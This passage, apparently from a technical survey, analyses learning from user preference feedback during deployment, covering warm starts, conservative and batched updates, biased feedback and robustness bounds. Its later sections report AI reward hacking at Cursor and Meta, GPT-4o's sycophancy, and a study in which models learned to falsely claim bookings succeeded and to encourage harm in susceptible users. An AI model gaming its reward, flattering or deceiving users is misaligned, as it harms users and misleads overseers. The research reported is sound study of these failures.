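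Drawing both answers from the current policy would avoid this. The bounded ratio also applies to the second answer, so the proof should extend with another factor exponential in η. Kang's proof already includes such a factor for each answer. Wu and colleagues' 2026 method with an optimistic bonus draws its second answer from the previous round's policy, so its regret stays logarithmic even when both answers count. Recent policies also do better in practice. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21 when both answers came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the reference policy.

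Even with this correction, the single rule still sometimes gives answers other than the best one. Some of this variety may be welcome, since users want different things, but in the theory it is a loss whenever one answer is better. A developer could avoid the loss by giving most users the answer that the fitted reward ranks first, and collecting comparisons from the randomised policy on a small share of prompts. This would again separate the policy used for learning from the one used to serve users.

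## Passing knowledge between training and deployment

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues start the deployment algorithm with every reward weight at zero and a data matrix that contains no comparisons. They describe deployment as the use of a trained model, but their analysis uses nothing from training. The regret bound, of order d√(κT), therefore does not depend on the number of training comparisons.

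Suppose training produced the estimate (1, 0) and the matrix with 100 and 4 on its diagonal, as in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. A learner that keeps both shows users answers A and B, and the average loss is 0.05. A learner that starts again from zero, with the identity matrix and the same radius of 1, can't rule out any of the three answers. It therefore shows users the widest pair, B and C, and the average loss is nine times as large.

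### What a warm start saves

A learner has a warm start if it begins with what it learned from earlier data. For the one-pass method, this only requires keeping the last estimate and matrix from training. The confidence set holds for all rounds simultaneously, so n training comparisons and T user comparisons can be treated as one sequence. This requires the features and the true weights to stay the same throughout.

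For example, suppose also that the training comparisons have feature differences of length 1 and cover all d directions evenly. The matrix then starts deployment with a value of about n/d in every direction, so no user comparison of length 1 has a width above √(d/n). Multiplying by a radius of order √d and summing over T rounds gives regret of order dT/√n, compared with d√T for a cold start, with an additional factor of √κ in both. The first is √(T/n) times the second, or a tenth of it when T is n/100.

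A model frozen after training has a gap of order d/√n, so over T rounds its total loss is also of order dT/√n. In units of d√n, and ignoring logarithms, the three bounds compare as follows:

| User comparisons | Cold start | Frozen model | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100n | 10 | 100 | 10 |

When there are few users, nearly all of the benefit comes from training, and learning from users does not improve the guarantee. The training data hardly matter once there are many users. However, real training data have uneven coverage, which favours learning during deployment because users may soon ask about something the data missed.

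*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for numerical rewards that gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the old data are unbiased and cover all directions evenly. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (2025) shows a similar effect in simulations of a different bandit problem. With 10 or 50 unbiased old observations, the algorithm explored less early on, and with 200 its regret stopped growing.

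### Combining old comparisons with new feedback

A warm start treats annotators' choices as if users had made them. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) instead models the annotator who made the old comparisons, using two parameters. Deliberateness multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula, so an annotator with a value of 0 guesses and one with a very high value nearly always picks the answer they think is better. Knowledgeability, λ, describes how close the annotator's own reward weights are to the true ones. Each weight differs from its true value by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ.

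The second parameter, λ, limits how much the learner trusts old data. Even a million comparisons from one rater can reveal only that rater's weights, so if λ is 10, each true weight still has a standard deviation of 0.1, as if the matrix were capped at 100 in every direction. The paper also suggests using λ to describe how closely one user's preferences match those of the general population.

The method is Thompson sampling, except that the learner uses the old comparisons to update its distribution over the weights before the first round. In simulations with ten options and four features, five old comparisons cut regret by 25 to 50%, even when they came from a rater whom Agnihotri and colleagues call mediocre. That rater has a deliberateness of 5 and would choose the better option 73% of the time when rewards differ by 0.2, compared with 55% at a deliberateness of 1. Real annotators may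 be much less decisive. The method still beat its baselines when the learner assumed the wrong values for the rater's parameters.

One term in the regret bound grows in proportion to T and shrinks only as the old dataset grows, so the bound is useful mainly for large datasets or short runs. The online feedback also consists of numerical scores, which suits a service that learns from ratings or an automatic judge, but not one that asks users to compare two answers.

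Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, use comparisons in both phases, but judge only the final policy. In each round, their learner gets a new comparison, adds a random batch of old ones, and updates the policy with a DPO loss and an exploration bonus like XPO's. They give the final gap as at most of order

√(d·d_hyb/T),

apart from logarithms and a factor exponential in the range of the rewards. Here d_hyb is the number of directions that the old data barely cover. Their lower bound for learning from T new comparisons alone is of order √(d²/T). If the old data miss only 41 of 4,096 directions, the formula promises a gap ten times smaller, or the same gap with a hundred times fewer new labels.

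This can't be right for every old dataset, because the formula doesn't depend on n, the number of old comparisons. In the paper's experiment, the old answers come from the reference policy, so an online learner could have collected the same comparisons. The lower bound for online learning then applies to all n + T comparisons, so the worst-case gap can't fall below order d/√(n + T). Saving most of the new labels therefore takes many more old ones. The error seems to come from a step in the proof that drops the well-covered directions, although each of them still adds to the total.

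The experiment used 100 features, 500 possible answers and 500 old comparisons. DPO trained on those comparisons alone produced a poor policy. After further online comparisons, the hybrid method had a smaller gap than purely online methods with the same total number of labels. The test was synthetic and small, but it shows that a dataset too limited to train a good policy can still speed up later learning.

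*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) also starts from a distribution fitted to old preferences, then chooses new comparisons only to find the best policy, which suits a second round of paid labelling. None of these three methods has a guarantee for the deployment problem of Li and colleagues, where the new feedback consists of comparisons and both answers count towards regret.

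### When old data mislead

If annotators and users want different things, a warm start can do harm. Suppose annotators put a weight of 1 on some feature, such as the length of an answer, while users put a weight of 0.5 on it, and the training data contain 100 units of information about the weight. After 400 user comparisons, each adding 0.25 units, the new data alone would give an estimate of about 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1. Pooling the old and new data gives about 0.75 with an apparent standard error of 0.07, so the pooled estimate looks more precise but is further from the users' true weight.

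Han and colleagues deal with this by computing both ranges, widening the pooled one to allow for a possible shift in preferences, and keeping only the values that lie in both. If the learner knows that the weight has shifted by at most 0.5, and the old data supply half the information in the pooled estimate, the allowance is half of 0.5, or 0.25. With a margin of one standard error, the pooled range is then 0.43 to 1.07 and the range from new data is 0.4 to 0.6, so the learner keeps 0.43 to 0.6. For a feature on which annotators and users agree, the allowance is zero and the learner gets the full benefit of the old data.

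The allowance has to differ between directions. Han and colleagues prove that if all a learner knows about the shift is its overall size, ρ, its worst-case regret is at least of order min(ρT, √(dT)), even when it knows the old weights exactly. With ρ = 0.01 and 4,096 features, the old weights stop helping in the worst case after about 41 million rounds, and until then the average loss can be of order 0.01 per round. A developer who knows that only the weight on length has changed can do much better.

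The developer must supply these allowances or estimate them from user feedback as it arrives, and Han and colleagues analyse both options. If the developer sets an allowance too low, the guarantee no longer covers the pooled range, and the warm start may or may not help.

Data that covers the old best policy is also not enough when conditions change. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) gives a counterexample in which each action affects what happens next. The best policies before and after the change can differ so much that finding the first teaches the learner nothing useful about the second. A pessimistic learner with a stored dataset needs good coverage only of the best policy, but this guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same.

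### Limiting the loss while learning

A learner can have low regret over a million rounds and still perform badly in the first week. A developer who already has a decent model in service may want a guarantee that learning will never make the service much worse than keeping that model unchanged. Conservative bandits, which theorists developed in 2016 and 2017, guarantee that after every round the learner's total reward is at least a set share, say 95%, of what the existing model would have earned.

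Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so the floor can't be a percentage of the released model's reward. If that model earns 1 per round, 5% is 0.05, but adding 10 to every reward makes it 0.55. The developer can instead set an allowance in units of reward, such as an average loss of 0.05 per round relative to the released model.

Before each round, the learner proposes an exploratory pair and calculates the largest plausible total shortfall in reward, relative to the released model, from everything it has shown so far plus this pair. If that total is at most 0.05 times the number of rounds so far, including this one, the user sees the pair. Otherwise the user gets the released model's answer, and the unused allowance carries over. For example, if a pair's lowest plausible average reward is 0.45 below the released model's, the learner must serve the released model's answers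 for eight rounds before it can show the pair in the ninth. As the margins of error narrow, the lowest plausible reward of a good pair rises, so the learner can explore more often.

The total loss stays within the allowance after every round, as long as the confidence set contains the true weights, but learning is slower. If m exploratory rounds can create a shortfall of at most C√m, the learner needs at most C²/(4ε²) rounds with the released model to stay within an allowance of ε per round. Each of those rounds adds the difference between the best model and the released one to the regret. The number of these rounds does not grow with T, so regret still grows like √T in the long run, but halving the allowance quadruples the limit on them. With C = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 1.7 billion rounds. As with the other guarantees at this dimension, a developer would have to use narrower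 margins than the proofs justify.

Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, combine this rule with a warm start. Their learner has numerical ratings from the past but no released model to fall back on, so it computes a pessimistic choice from the old data and uses that as the safe option. It builds up a budget by playing safe, then spends the budget on optimistic choices. The safe option is worth at most

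2√(d·(8d log 6 + 8 log(1/δ))/m)

less than the average of the m old choices, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten features, 10,000 old ratings and 95% confidence, this is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which hardly makes the option safe. A million ratings bring it down to 0.08. In simulations, the method did nearly as well as whichever was better, relying on the old data or learning online. For a chatbot, the released model is a more natural safe option, since the developer has usually tested it before release.

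### Changing the model in batches

The one-pass method can update after every comparison, but many services change their models only occasionally. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) gives practical reasons for deploying a fixed policy. Updating in near real time requires special infrastructure, and a policy that keeps changing needs constant and costly monitoring. A developer may also want to test each new version before release.

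A standard argument for linear bandits shows that the learner can leave its rule for choosing answers unchanged until the determinant of the data matrix V has doubled since the last update. The determinant measures how much the learner knows in all directions together. Between updates, the widths the learner uses are at most √2 times those it would get by updating every round, so the regret bound grows by at most the same factor.

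If the matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, its determinant is 400. The determinant doubles after 100 more units of information about the first feature, or after only 4 more about the second. The model therefore changes soon after users raise topics on which it has little data, and rarely while they stay on topics the data already covers well.

If feature differences have length at most 1 and the matrix starts as the identity, the learner needs at most d·log₂(1 + T/d) updates. For d = 4,096 features and T = 10,000 user comparisons, this limit is about 7,300, which is too high to call the updates occasional. After a warm start from n = 1,000,000 evenly spread training comparisons, the limit becomes d·log₂(1 + T/n), or about 59, so a well-trained model can go much longer between updates.

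A service that updates its model on a fixed schedule lacks this protection. In the earlier example, about 357 comparisons of A and B were enough to rule out B, and users lost 18 units in total. If the service waits for 10,000 comparisons on that prompt before it changes the model, users lose 500 units. A service can avoid much of this loss by keeping the language model fixed and updating only the small linear layer that chooses among its answers.

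### Training the next model on deployment data

After deployment, the developer has a record of what users asked and which answers they preferred. A learner with low regret will have shown mostly good answers, so the record contains little information about poor ones. This may matter, depending on what the next model is for.

If the goal and the available information stay the same, the thin coverage does limited harm. A pessimistic learner needs data about the best policy, and a low-regret learner collects plenty of comparisons near it. The earlier results showed that one method can achieve nearly the best worst-case rates for both regret and the final policy. A greedy learner is more likely to be misled, because data consisting mostly of comparisons between the same few good answers resembles the four-answer dataset of Zhu and colleagues, on which one unlucky comparison can mislead it.

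Xu and colleagues study what happens when people change the task between one deployment and the next. In the first task, the learner earns rewards while it learns. In the second, it must propose a fixed policy from the data it has. They show that for some changes to the task, every method satisfies

(gap in the second task) × √(regret in the first) ≥ a constant

in the worst case. If regret grows at the usual rate of √T, the gap in the second task can't shrink faster than T^(−1/4), whereas pure exploration would achieve T^(−1/2). After a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are 0.032 and 0.001.

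One of their examples has two actions and two measured outcomes. Suppose the actions are two styles of answer, confident and cautious, and the outcomes are user approval and accuracy. At first the developer cares only about approval, which is 0.5 for the confident style and 0.25 for the cautious one. Accuracy is 0.5 for the confident style and either 0.45 or 0.55 for the cautious one. A few dozen tries show that users dislike the cautious style, so a low-regret learner largely stops using it. If the developer later decides to optimise accuracy, the learner needs about 400 tries of the cautious style to tell 0.45 from 0.55 with reasonable confidence. Making those tries in advance would have reduced total approval by 100 units, with no benefit to the first task.

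The same problem arises when the next model can use more information. Suppose the first model can't tell experts from beginners, and the confident style is better on average. The cautious style may still be better for beginners, but finding out is of little use to the learner until it can treat the two groups differently.

Xu and colleagues simulated both changes, comparing a standard optimistic method with a version of it that chose at random in 10% of rounds. The standard method's average regret in the first task fell towards zero, but its gap in the second task stayed constant. With 10% random choices, the gap went to zero and the average regret stayed constant. In the example with two styles, the random choices would show the cautious style in at least 5% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, that gives about 500 tries, somewhat more than the roughly 400 needed for the second task, and loses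 125 units of approval. The simulations used parameters close to those in the proof, so they show that the conflict can occur but not how common it is.

The best share of random rounds depends on the lengths of both deployments, so 10% is not a general recommendation. Xu and colleagues find that if the next policy will serve T′ rounds, about T′^(2/3) random rounds in the first task minimize the total loss over both tasks, up to constants. For T′ of one million, this is about 10,000 rounds, which is 10% of a first deployment of 100,000 rounds but 1% of a first deployment of a million. If the first deployment is shorter than 10,000 rounds, the learner should explore throughout. If it is longer than about 100 million, ordinary learning already explores enough.

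A shift in users' preferences can create the same conflict even if the developer's goal stays fixed. Suppose one answer leads another by 0.2, and an adversary may later change their rewards by up to 0.5 in total. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss gives the leading answer 70% of the time. To find this mix, the learner must measure the lead accurately, which requires trying the worse answer more often than it can while keeping regret low. More releases don't necessarily solve the problem either. When the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer, Xu and colleagues construct a series of tasks, exponentially long in the layer's width, on which an optimistic learner loses at least a constant amount per task.

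These are worst-case results for single actions with measured outcomes. With language models, the developer can also get around these limits by paying annotators between releases, which the two-task setting does not allow. In the example with two styles, annotators could check the accuracy of 400 cautious answers without any user having to read them. The developer can use the deployment record to find out which prompts matter, then buy labels for the answers that the old model avoided. This works for accuracy, but less well for preferences that only users can report.

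A new model with different features can't use the old matrix, so to reuse the record, the developer has to store the comparisons, even though the one-pass method could discard them.

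## What real user feedback does to the assumptions

The deployment guarantees assume that a user reads two answers and always reports a preference. They also assume that all users share one fixed reward, report their preferences honestly with Bradley–Terry noise, and make each choice independently of the others. In practice, users leave a heart on one answer in a thousand, complain in their next message, or delete the code a model has just written. Companies train models on these signals. Some report clear gains, and some have had to correct or withdraw the result.

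### How often users respond

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a message. About 0.1% of messages get one. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the learner needed about 390 comparisons, during which users incurred 39 units of regret. If a heart gave as much information as a comparison, collecting 390 hearts would take about 390,000 rounds, and users would incur about 39,000 units of regret.

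If users respond in a random fraction q of rounds, the worst-case regret bound grows by a factor of 1/√q, or about 32 for q = 0.001. Regret on easy pairs grows by a larger factor because it started far below the worst case.

Users can also judge an answer in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and used a language model to classify them. About 82% expressed no explicit opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

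Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback in the same collection. They read 34 WildChat conversations and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages. In 74 conversations from LMSYS, where people mainly come to compare models, they counted 43. The samples are small, but most of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request, or a request for missing information, as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues, when they build their training data, treat a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval. A user who asks for more detail could therefore count as dissatisfied in one study and satisfied in the other.

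When a live learner relies on automatic labels, the classifier's mistakes add to the users' own. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that they had marked as feedback. It assigned the correct class (positive, negative or none) to 55% of messages.

### Which answers get a response

Sparse feedback slows learning, and it also biases the reward model if some kinds of answer are more likely to get a response than others. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, for example, and in Meta's training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one as an average message. In a logistic model of a rare event, doubling the chance adds log 2, or 0.69, to the reward. If the model attributed the whole difference to the goodbye, it would add as much reward for saying "bye" as for an improvement that led people to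 prefer an answer in 67% of direct comparisons.

Refusals have the opposite problem, since users tend to dislike them even when the model was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues built a dataset of 186,000 user reactions and had a language model correct 572 complaints about justified refusals, or 0.3% of the data. On sensitive requests, their smaller reward model preferred the proper refusal in 90.4% of test pairs with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, its accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them, so the uncorrected model had largely learned to prefer compliance.

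Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When they read examples, they found users praising a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

User feedback is still useful despite these biases. Peng and colleagues' larger reward model scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and pick the correct answer, while the best of the eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the more general RewardBench, however, their model scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%.

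Training a policy directly on the reactions gave weaker results. Liu and colleagues rewarded answers that users had praised and penalised those they had criticised. With the LMSYS data, this left Vicuna-7B, a small 2023 model, at 6.09 on MT-Bench and lowered its score on WildBench, a set of harder requests, from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had a stronger model use the complaints to rewrite the criticised answers. Training on the rewritten answers raised the MT-Bench score to 6.68 but still lowered the WildBench score, to 24.5. Training on the stronger model's answers to randomly chosen requests raised the WildBench score to 28.9.

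Users' reactions are also not independent. When Peng and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed but drew it from ten times as many users, the reward model consistently improved. A standard formula from survey statistics suggests why. If each user gives m ratings and any two ratings from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, then n ratings are equivalent to only n/(1 + 0.1(m − 1)) independent ones. A thousand ratings are therefore equivalent to about 530 independent ratings if they come from 100 users, but only about 90 if they come from 10. The confidence sets in the theory would treat both datasets as a thousand independent ratings.

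### Low regret against a biased signal

Suppose users' choices follow r + b, where r is the true value of an answer to the user and b is a bias, such as a liking for flattery. If a* is the truly best answer and the model shows a, the user loses

r(a*) − r(a) = [(r + b)(a*) − (r + b)(a)] + [b(a) − b(a*)].

The first bracket is at most the regret measured on the biased reward, which the deployment algorithms keep low. The second is how much the bias favours the answer shown. Regret theorems do not bound it, and it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

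For example, suppose a candid answer is worth 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, but flattery adds 0.5 to the reward that determines users' choices. Users then prefer the flattering answer 57% of the time. An efficient learner soon learns this bias and shows the flattering answer almost always, so its regret per round, measured against the biased reward, falls towards zero. But users lose 0.2 in actual value per prompt, or about 200,000 units over a million prompts, which is twice as much as they would lose if the model picked between the two answers at random.

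More comparisons would not reveal the problem, because they depend only on the sum r + b. Annotators can be biased too, and a policy trained on their judgements can over-optimise that bias in the same way, but a developer can have other people judge the final policy before releasing it. A service that learns from its users needs a similar check from outside the feedback, such as expert judgements, tests of correctness, or a record of how things turned out for the user.

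### Systems that learn from live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described two systems that come close to continual deployment learning. Meta's experiment was a retraining followed by a live test. The operators report the following:

| System | Signal | Time between updates | Measured change | Reward hacking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab (2025) | Whether the programmer accepts a suggestion | 1.5–2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | None |
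| Cursor Composer 1.5 (2026) | Users' responses, including to its edits | About 5 hours at the fastest | 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups | Broken tool calls, unnecessary questions |
| Meta AI test (2025) | Hearts on messages | One retraining of 1–2 days | Up to 28% more hearts | Unnecessary goodbyes |

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is p − 0.25, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The learner samples from its current model and adds no exploration bonus. Its update formula requires suggestions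 from the model being updated, so Cursor deploys new versions quickly.

Tab gets a response to nearly everything it shows, so it satisfies the first assumption of the theory better than a chatbot does. Programmers judge one suggestion at a time instead of comparing two, which makes the problem closer to a logistic bandit. Together, the two reported changes left the number of accepted suggestions almost the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The gain came mainly from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

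An acceptance is still only a rough measure of value. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system of the same kind, in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if they were only thinking or answering the phone. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how much accepted code programmers kept, alongside the acceptance rate. For a new version of GitHub's Copilot completions, the acceptance rate rose by 12%, and accepted and retained characters rose by 20%.

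*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' sessions. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens from these sessions, turns them into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version against benchmarks before release. The paper reports improvements from a live comparison among real users but gives no error margins.

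Both of Composer's reward hacks exploited rounds without feedback. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Training then made incorrect calls more common on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting incorrect calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. It made far fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

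Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because people trying to finish their work complain when something goes wrong. This is plausible for code, which soon fails if it is wrong. But it depends on users noticing the fault and on the reward capturing what they want. Cursor caught the fall in editing by monitoring the model's behaviour separately from the reward.

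In Meta's test, the reward model learned to predict hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each. A small weight on hearts raised their number by 9.7%, and a larger one by 28%. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.034), because a million prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts.

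The helpfulness score, which reflects paid annotators' preferences, fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, respectively. With the larger weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to return the following week. That correlation came from ordinary conversations and may not hold for a chatbot trained to collect hearts.

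### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a larger failure of this kind when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. But long-term satisfaction is harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that signals such as whether a user returns are difficult to predict from individual answers.

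A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the shift worse.

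The standard tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says its trials with users look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a trial can catch a bad model that users dislike, but it can't catch a bias in the ratings themselves, because a model that has learned the bias will do well on both the reward and the trial. Side-by-side comparisons, the form of feedback that the theory assumes, have the same weakness if users prefer a flattering answer to a candid one when they see both.

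Afterwards, OpenAI said that behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability could block a release even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release. Most of these changes add a judgement that does not come from ordinary users' ratings.

### Learning which users to manipulate

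Before this episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had tested how far such training could go, using simulated users and models that are now old and small, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, another language model rated its answers, and the researchers trained the first model to give more answers like those rated highly. The experiment covered 128,000 starting situations of four kinds: conversations resembling therapy, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

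Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training. In the booking tasks, the tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval.

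The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when just 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving the others suitable advice. The regret formula shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from each susceptible user and −1 from everyone else. Encouraging everyone would average −0.96, so a model learns not to do it if it can't tell the users apart, but one that can will earn +1 whenever it encourages a susceptible user. Because regret compares each answer with the highest-reward answer to the same prompt, a learner with low regret has to learn to encourage these users.

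Training with paid annotators carries less of this risk. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model normally knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. In deployment, the user who judges the answer also wrote the prompt, which may reveal how to please them.

Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better. In the booking tasks, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then discouraged users from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed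 none when 2% of users were susceptible.

The experiment shows what behavior this kind of training can produce when users reward it, but not how many real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and programming questions. Meta's test and the GPT-4o update later showed milder effects on the public, mainly in tone and flattery. Neither account reports that the model singled out susceptible users or describes a test for whether it did.

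### Algorithms that tolerate false feedback

Theorists have an answer to dishonest users. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees both answers and the user's true choice, and can reverse the reported choice in up to C rounds. Their algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood but gives less weight to comparisons with large widths, where a single false label would move the estimate most. With κ defined as before, regret is at most of order

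κd√T + κdC,

ignoring logarithms. A refined version for logistic preferences removes κ from the first term but not from the second. They also prove that regret must grow in proportion to C in the worst case.

The protection slows learning even if nobody attacks. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the better answer's lead grows by about one win for every ten comparisons. Fifty reversed choices can change that lead by 100. A learner that must allow for them has to keep comparing for at least 1,000 rounds instead of about 390, incurring 100 units of regret. It also gives less weight to the most informative comparisons. If the developer doesn't know C, the algorithm needs an estimate, and a cautious one slows learning.

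The two terms in the bound are equal when C is √T, which is 1,000 reversals in a million rounds. That is enough to cover a few saboteurs, but a bias that most users share has a far larger effect. In the example of the candid and flattering answers, honest choices would favour the candid answer 55% of the time, and the bias lowers this to 43%. That has the same effect as reversing about 12% of all choices, or 124,000 in a million, so the second term grows as fast as T. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) has the same limit for a fixed set of options, because its regret bound grows more slowly than T only if the total corruption does.

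False labels are also a risk in stored data, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies that risk for DPO. The 572 complaints about refusals show how much damage a small, concentrated error can do in such data. Nearly all of them pushed the reward model in the same direction, whereas they would hardly have mattered if they had been spread evenly over the 186,000 reactions.

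### Preferences that change

Users' preferences can also change over time, through fashion, new needs or experience with the model. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2021) addresses this with dynamic regret, which compares the learner's choices with a sequence of choices that can change from round to round. *ANACONDA* (2022) explains that if preferences can change without limit, any algorithm's worst-case dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

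The guarantees therefore depend on the amount of change. For ordinary bandits with K options and L changes in the rewards over T rounds, *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) gives the optimal rate of regret as √(KLT). With 10 options and 10 changes in a million rounds, this is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per round. With a change every thousand rounds, it is 0.1 per round however long the service runs. Early methods needed the number of changes in advance, but later ones adapt to it. *ANACONDA* also uses a more lenient measure of change, for example one that includes only the times when a different option starts to beat all the others.

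To track changing preferences, a learner has to discount old feedback, which limits how small a difference it can detect. With the discount factor of 0.99 from the earlier method for drifting rewards, the 95% margin of error on an observed win rate never falls below about 7 percentage points. The learner could then never be confident that an answer with a 55% win rate is the better one, although 390 comparisons would be enough if preferences stayed fixed.

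Another problem is that the model can change what people want. Suppose months of flattery lead users to expect it. Dynamic regret compares each answer with the best one under the users' current preferences, so the learner incurs no regret for having changed them. Under a fixed standard, the change would count as a loss, but someone has to choose that standard because it can't be derived from the preference comparisons.

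### Users who want different things

If users disagree, a single reward fitted to all their choices may not identify the answer with the highest average value. Suppose 70% of users slightly prefer answer A, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly prefer answer B, with a difference of 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 52% of comparisons, so the fitted reward ranks it first, even though A is worth 0.5 less than B on average. This happens because each comparison counts as one vote, and a reward difference four times as large only raises a user's probability of choosing their preferred answer from 73% to 98%.

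Learning separate reward weights for each user would solve this but require much more data. If M users send T prompts in equal shares, the learner has a separate problem with T/M rounds for each user, and adding up the bounds gives total regret of order d√(κMT). This is √M times the bound for a single shared reward, so it is a thousand times larger for a million users. If every user's weights were a mixture of ten known profiles, the learner would need to estimate only ten numbers per user. With a million users and 4,096 features, the bound would then be about 2.4 times the shared one. However, the profiles would have to be obtained first, and the guarantee would not hold for users whose weights aren't a mixture of them.

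A learner can also start from the general population's weights and gradually adjust them to the individual, as Agnihotri and colleagues' model allows. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would pool feedback from people who do similar work.

Personalisation doesn't remove bias in a user's own feedback. Someone who rewards flattery will get more of it, and the model will have more information about how to flatter them. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, because such a model may behave normally with everyone except the user whose feedback shaped it. To find such cases, a developer has to examine conversations with the affected users, since generic test prompts may never contain the cue.

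## What an average guarantee leaves out

A model that harms only a few identifiable users can still have an excellent average score. Regret adds up losses and the sub-optimality gap averages them, so neither shows whether the loss comes from many slightly clumsy answers or from one disastrous answer.

### One disastrous answer in a million

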